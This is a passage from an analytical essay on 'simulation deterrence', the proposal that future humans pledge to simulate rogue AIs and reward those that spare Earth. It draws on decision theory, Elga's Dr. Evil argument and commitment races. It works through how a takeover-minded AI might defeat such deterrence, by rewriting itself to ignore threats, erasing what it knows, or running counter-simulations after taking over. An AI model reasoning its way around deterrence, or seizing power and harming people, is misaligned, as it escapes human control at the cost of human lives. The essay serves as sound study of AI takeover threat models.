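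Buck Shlegeris advised Matolcsi that people should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after the transition to advanced AI, and to carrying out the scheme if it still seems good. He warned that acausal trade could be very dangerous and that unnecessarily strong commitments were unwise. Matolcsi agreed about the danger, but worried that his future self would think carefully, with nothing of his own at stake, and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested promising to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the costs and benefits were roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

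That wording leaves open how the winners should count benefits. On a causal view, the benefits fall to zero once they have won, so the promise lapses in every world where it was supposed to apply. Matolcsi could fix this by specifying that the winners should count benefits as people did before the outcome.

Shlegeris's version might still be enough for some AIs. One commenter argued that an AI unsure whether the winners would reward it would put the chance at 50 percent and take the deal. With ten planets on offer, this argument holds if the AI's chance of being in a simulation is above one in six. If that chance is one in ten, the AI would need to be more than 90 percent sure of the reward, and a promise to think about the matter is unlikely to make it that confident.

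### Devices that would hold the winners to their word

Some agreements are only possible before the outcome is known. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of insurance, which you can't buy for your house after lightning has struck it. It discusses deals such as the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which will come out ahead. Simulation deterrence has a similar structure. While people don't know whether humans will keep control, they have a reason to want winners to help losers, and that reason goes away once they know they have won.

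Law would probably be a weak way to make the civilization carry out the policy. Forethought points out that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a future contract. An escrow agent can't hold wealth that nobody owns yet. A later legislature could repeal any statute about the planets, and a simulated AI might have no right to sue. A foundation with its own territory would be a little safer, since it could pay without asking permission each time, but the rest of the civilization could still take its planets.

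An AI built to keep the policy might be harder to overrule. Forethought suggests that rival powers could hand decisions to AI systems that would retaliate even when retaliation no longer made sense, like the Soviet Dead Hand but able to respond in proportion. A country could also install systems that would damage the country if it broke an agreement. Forethought worries that the other side might not be able to check what such a system would do.

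If people had built a program before the takeover to carry out the policy, an AI in a lost world might be able to examine the copy there and work out what the same program would do in a world that humans won. This would be much better evidence than a pledge. But the AI would also have to believe that the winners had left the program alone, and a civilization capable of building advanced AI safely could probably rewrite it. The people who built the program would also have needed to make it reliable before anyone knew how to control advanced AI, and the AI in the lost world has just seen people fail at that.

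A program that nobody could rewrite would also prevent people from correcting a mistake. Forethought's main objection to early agreements is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where every citizen received a voucher for a share of the national wealth and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. In simulation deterrence, the winners might discover that they could not run convincing simulations without making the people inside them suffer. Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that the scheme would violate later ethical rules about creating intelligence.

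Forethought proposes several safeguards. One is to cap the share of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent, which would hardly affect a scheme that needs a few planets. Another is to set a time limit or a review date. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after thirty years. A review would be riskier here, because the winners would already know they had won. The parties could also agree to let a future AI model cancel the deal if it judged that they had made it unwisely.

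An escape clause lowers *h* because it makes the winners less likely to carry out the policy. If the AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will use the clause, *h* can't be higher than 0.8. An *h* of 0.8 is too low for an AI that puts its chance of being simulated at 0.1, but an AI that puts it at 0.2 needs an *h* of only a little over 0.4.

It also matters what reasons would allow the winners to cancel the policy. If they could cancel it only because the simulations required cruelty, only some civilizations would do so. If they could cancel it because they no longer stood to gain, every civilization that won could do so, and the AI in a lost world would know this before it decided.

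## AIs that refuse to respond to threats

An AI might expect the winners to carry out their policy and still refuse to change its behavior because of it. If a civilization can become known for penalizing AIs that harm people, an AI can become known for ignoring penalties, and then nobody has a reason to announce them.

A LessWrong commenter objected to Nelson's plan in 2010, arguing that a rogue AI could rewrite itself before it first looked at the outside world so that it couldn't understand such threats. A civilization that simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, so the threat would have no effect. The AI would be like the family that Schelling's kidnapper can't contact.

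The reply was that the civilization could still penalize an AI that rewrote itself to ignore threats. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to rewrite itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* notes that carrying out a failed threat may be trivial for someone powerful enough. Shutting down a program would be similarly trivial for a civilization that owned galaxies.

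A commenter then worked out when self-modification would pay. As in Nelson's story, the AI wants only to finish one calculation. Let *B* be its chance of finishing if it ignores threats and turns the Earth into computing hardware, and let *G* be its chance if it leaves the Earth alone. An AI that ignores threats succeeds only if its world is real, because simulators would shut it down. If *p* is its chance of being in a simulation, self-modification pays only if

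*B* × (1 − *p*) > *G*.

Suppose *B* is 0.99, the chance that the world is real is 0.9, and *G* is 0.95. The left side is 0.891, which is less than 0.95, so the AI does better by staying able to understand the threat. It would gain by rewriting itself only if *p* were below about 0.04.

This calculation assumes that simulators always carry out the penalty. If they carry it out only with probability *h*, and otherwise let the AI continue, an AI that ignores threats succeeds with probability *B* × (1 − *p* × *h*). With the same numbers, self-modification improves the AI's chance of success whenever *h* is below about 0.4.

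The calculation also keeps *p* the same whatever the AI does. If civilizations stopped simulating AIs that ignore threats, such an AI could be sure its world was real. Its chance of success would be 0.99, and ignoring threats would be the better choice.

An AI that learns from human writing may read about Nelson's promise long before it can rewrite itself, so it may never have the chance to do so without knowing about the promise. It could still erase what it had learned, but simulators could penalize it for that. And an AI that had lost the ability to think about simulators couldn't accept rewards from them either.

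### When refusing threats pays

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers an AI that cares only about its own reward. Humans plan to simulate many copies of it if they win, and to give no reward to copies that betray people. Soares calls this a threat "in the technical sense", because the humans would harm the AI, at a loss to themselves, in order to change its behavior. If the AI is the kind that gives in to threats, people will create many copies of it, which get half the possible reward on average. If it is the kind that refuses, nobody gains by threatening it, so there will probably be only one of it, with the full reward.

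Soares argues that a threat can influence such an AI only if the threatener would carry it out even when certain that it would achieve nothing. Someone who defends a threat by saying that it might work doesn't meet this condition. He allows that the AI might give in to a threatener who was too stupid to stop, provided that nobody else could profit by imitating one. But he expects that other agents would damage their own minds and hide the evidence if this got them some of the AI's resources.

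The argument for refusing depends on how many civilizations would make threats anyway. Suppose 100 civilizations can each demand one planet from an AI and inflict a loss worth ten planets if it refuses. An AI that always gives in loses 100 planets. If it always refuses and the civilizations know this, only those willing to carry out a useless threat will still make one. If there are five of them, the AI loses the equivalent of 50 planets, so refusing is better. If there are twenty, it loses the equivalent of 200, so giving in is better unless that would attract more threats.

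The AI has an advantage over the civilization because the civilization can watch a simulated AI refuse, whereas the AI in a lost world never sees the civilization penalize anyone. A civilization that cared only about results could learn from its first few simulations that its threat didn't work, and stop carrying it out. To avoid this influence, it would have to settle its policy before seeing how the simulated AIs respond.

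### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel where the other driver can see it. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

The outcome of such a race depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment, and only indirectly on when each agent commits. An agent that thinks for longer may discover that the other has already committed and then have to adapt, so it is under pressure to commit before it has thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to punish bullies severely. They use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so each regards the other's reasonable demands as bullying, and when they meet years later they go to war.

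In simulation deterrence, the equivalent of a crash happens when a civilization has committed to penalizing every AI that harms people and an AI has committed to ignoring penalties. The simulated AIs suffer, and the people in lost worlds die. In the example with 100 civilizations, if all of them commit before learning what the AI will do, the AI's refusal deters none of them and it loses 1,000 planets.

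Yudkowsky replied that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into these races. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other person slightly less than $5 on average, no matter how early they made it. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to extend this answer from one game to a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve.

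DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, examines the similar policy of insisting on a fair share and rejecting unfair demands. The policy prevents unfair demands only if the other side's choice depends on it. Two agents could accept the same decision theory and still picture the situation differently, notice different evidence, use different reasoning shortcuts, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. So one agent's decision to be fair may be weak evidence of what the other will do. DiGiovanni's doubts apply equally to an AI that refuses threats.

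A threatener can commit to its demand in the hope that the AI will see the commitment and give in, just as an AI can commit to refusing in the hope that threateners will see this and drop their demands. DiGiovanni argues that updateless reasoning doesn't remove this problem. If each agent refuses to let knowledge of the other's demand weaken its own position, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

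In a reply to a reader, he adds that competition favors agents whose commitments lead observers to treat them better. He sees no similar pressure to keep commitments that others don't observe before making their own. A civilization can observe an AI's commitment by watching an accurate copy of the AI, but this meets his condition only if the civilization hasn't already fixed its own policy.

An AI can also defend against threats without refusing them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI an additional goal that it cares about as much as its original one, in the hope that threateners will target the additional goal and less will be lost if they carry out the threat. The AI responds to both kinds of threat in the same way, so the threatener is no worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in would harm the threatener. But the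 threatener must believe that the AI cares about the additional goal, or it will keep targeting the original one.

### Threats and offers

An AI has no similar reason to refuse offers. The difference between a threat and an offer depends on what the AI would have had without the policy. The table shows this for an AI that wants planets in the real universe and counts the penalty as a loss of ten planets.

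| Policy | What the AI does | Result in the won world | Result in the lost world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes Earth | Nothing | Keeps everything |
| Ten planets for sparing Earth | Takes Earth | Nothing | Keeps everything |
| Ten planets for sparing Earth | Spares Earth | Gains ten planets | Gives up one planet |
| Penalty for taking Earth | Takes Earth | Loses ten planets' worth | Keeps everything |
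| Penalty for taking Earth | Spares Earth | Nothing | Gives up one planet |

The penalty leaves an AI worse off whether it obeys or refuses, so an AI known for refusing could gain if civilizations abandoned the policy. An AI that ignores the offer is no better or worse off than if the offer had never been made, so it would gain nothing by discouraging civilizations from offering it planets.

Nelson's plan is harder to classify, because whether his promise is an offer or a threat depends on what the rogue AI wants. The promise is an offer if the AI wants its calculation finished in as many possible histories as it can. Such an AI loses nothing when Nelson shuts down its copy in the won world, since nobody would have built that copy without his promise, and it gains if he lets a cooperative copy finish. Some early readers redescribed the plan as cooperation between the rogue AI and the friendly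 one. But if the AI cares only about its own chance of finishing, the promise is a threat, because in the earlier calculation simulations lower that chance from 0.99 to at most 0.95.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what to compare a proposal with. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. He cites Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick treats it as a threat because the slave would prefer the morally required course of events.

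A simulator who created AIs and routinely deleted them could likewise describe letting one survive as an offer. But if people owe the minds they create a decent existence, the offer would actually be a threat. Matolcsi's proposal avoids this by giving planets to AIs that spare their humans and, in most cases, a safe server to AIs that don't. He wants AIs to benefit from being created, partly so that they won't see the bargain as a threat.

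His other reasons are moral. He thinks it is wrong to try to make things go as badly as possible by another agent's standards, even if that agent isn't conscious, and worse if it is. He would prefer the people in the simulations to be actors from outside or to have no conscious experience. If this would reveal the simulation, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make even those who had suffered glad to have existed.

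These scruples could reveal to some AIs that their world is real. If simulators refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it wasn't in one of their simulations, so Matolcsi accepts that they would have to create some. But he would not create an AI that could never be glad to exist. A permanently miserable AI could therefore infer that it wasn't in one of these simulations and was free to kill everyone. Matolcsi considers such an AI unlikely and accepts the risk.

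He is less generous to AIs that care only about surviving or finishing a limited task. He would guarantee their survival or success only if they built a successor that shares human values and handed power to it. An AI that merely left people alone would have a 50 percent chance, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25 percent chance. Any chance of survival is a gain for a copy that would otherwise not have existed. But an AI that was sure its world was real before it heard of the simulations might still see the scheme as a threat.

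### Whether Dr. Evil should surrender

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga places Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages. The Force threatens a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the station and has ten minutes to surrender.

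Elga argues that a person should consider two predicaments equally likely if they occur in the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. Dr. Evil should therefore think it 50 percent likely that he is the duplicate, and that makes the risk of torture too great.

Part of Elga's argument uses a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. Only the original person wakes up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes should still think heads 10 percent likely. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this assumes what he is trying to prove. Someone who began 90 percent sure of being the original should, on waking, raise their estimate of heads to 50 percent. The estimate stays at 10 percent only for someone who already considered both identities equally likely. Azhar and colleagues still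 think it reasonable to consider them equally likely, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk, where there are good grounds for a particular probability, with uncertainty, where there are none. If he is right, an AI might have no definite value of *p* to put into the formula.

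Elga's principle also covers less than simulation deterrence needs, because it applies only to similar predicaments within the same possible world. He calls it absurd to give equal belief to similar predicaments in different possible worlds, since you would then have to think it as likely as not that you were a brain in a vat. If a simulated AI and the AI in a lost world belong to different possible worlds, an AI must first judge how likely each world is, as in the running example.

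If the Force duplicated only villains it expected to surrender, Dr. Evil would be in the same position as the victim of Schwarz's blackmailer. Causal decision theory would recommend surrender if he feared torture enough, while an updateless Dr. Evil might refuse.

He might also refuse out of loyalty to himself. A LessWrong commenter who imagined facing such a threat answered, "Bring on the torture!" The commenter would accept pain as a copy to help the original win in the world that mattered. A duplicate that cared more about destroying the Earth than about its own suffering could reason the same way. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't help Nelson's AI, because that AI also values finishing the calculation in a simulation. Loyalty also wouldn't lead an AI that wants real planets to refuse Matolcsi's offer, since a copy that earns ten planets serves the goal it shares with the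 original.

### Competing simulations

Elga was uncomfortable with his conclusion because it implied that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his station with 98 brains in the same mental state as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then be 98 percent sure that he was one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

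Lucius Bushnaq raised a similar objection to Matolcsi's proposal. After taking over, an AI could run simulations in which young AIs take over and are not penalized. The simulations would only need to be good enough to fool a young AI. If humans rarely win, there are far more victorious AIs than victorious civilizations, so each AI needs to run relatively few simulations.

Suppose that humans win one time in a hundred and that every winner, human or AI, runs 1,000 simulations. The expected number of young AIs is then 10 in human simulations, 990 in AI simulations and 0.99 in the real world. Including the AI simulations lowers a young AI's confidence that humans are simulating it from about 91 percent to 1 percent.

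Adding simulations run by victorious AIs wouldn't affect an AI that wants real planets if nothing it did in them gained or lost it any. There would still be about ten human-run simulations for every real takeover. If the AI is offered ten planets for giving up one, it should spare Earth when *h* is above about 1 percent, however many of these simulations the victorious AIs add.

Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to rewarding the AIs, and that it would be hard to offer them more than humans would. In this example, if young AIs wanted planets for themselves and fully trusted the humans, each victorious AI would have to give its simulated copies about 100 planets in total to cancel the human offer, just to keep one planet. An AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't do this, whereas some people would give up many planets to save the Earth. An AI that only wanted as many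 paperclips as possible couldn't bribe its copies at all, because the planets it gave them would have become paperclips anyway.

An AI that cares only about its own survival or reward is a harder case, since it resembles the brains in Dr. Evil's station. After conquering the universe, it could simulate its own early life many times and give every copy a long and successful future. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he still thinks the AI should leave the people on Earth alone, because that would take few resources and would improve its chances if humans were simulating it.

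A victorious AI would also have to run these simulations after it was safe, when they could no longer causally affect its younger self. The younger AI can't observe whether it will later run them, or whether a human civilization will reward it. But it knows its own goals, so it may be able to predict its own future behavior more easily than that of people it has never met.
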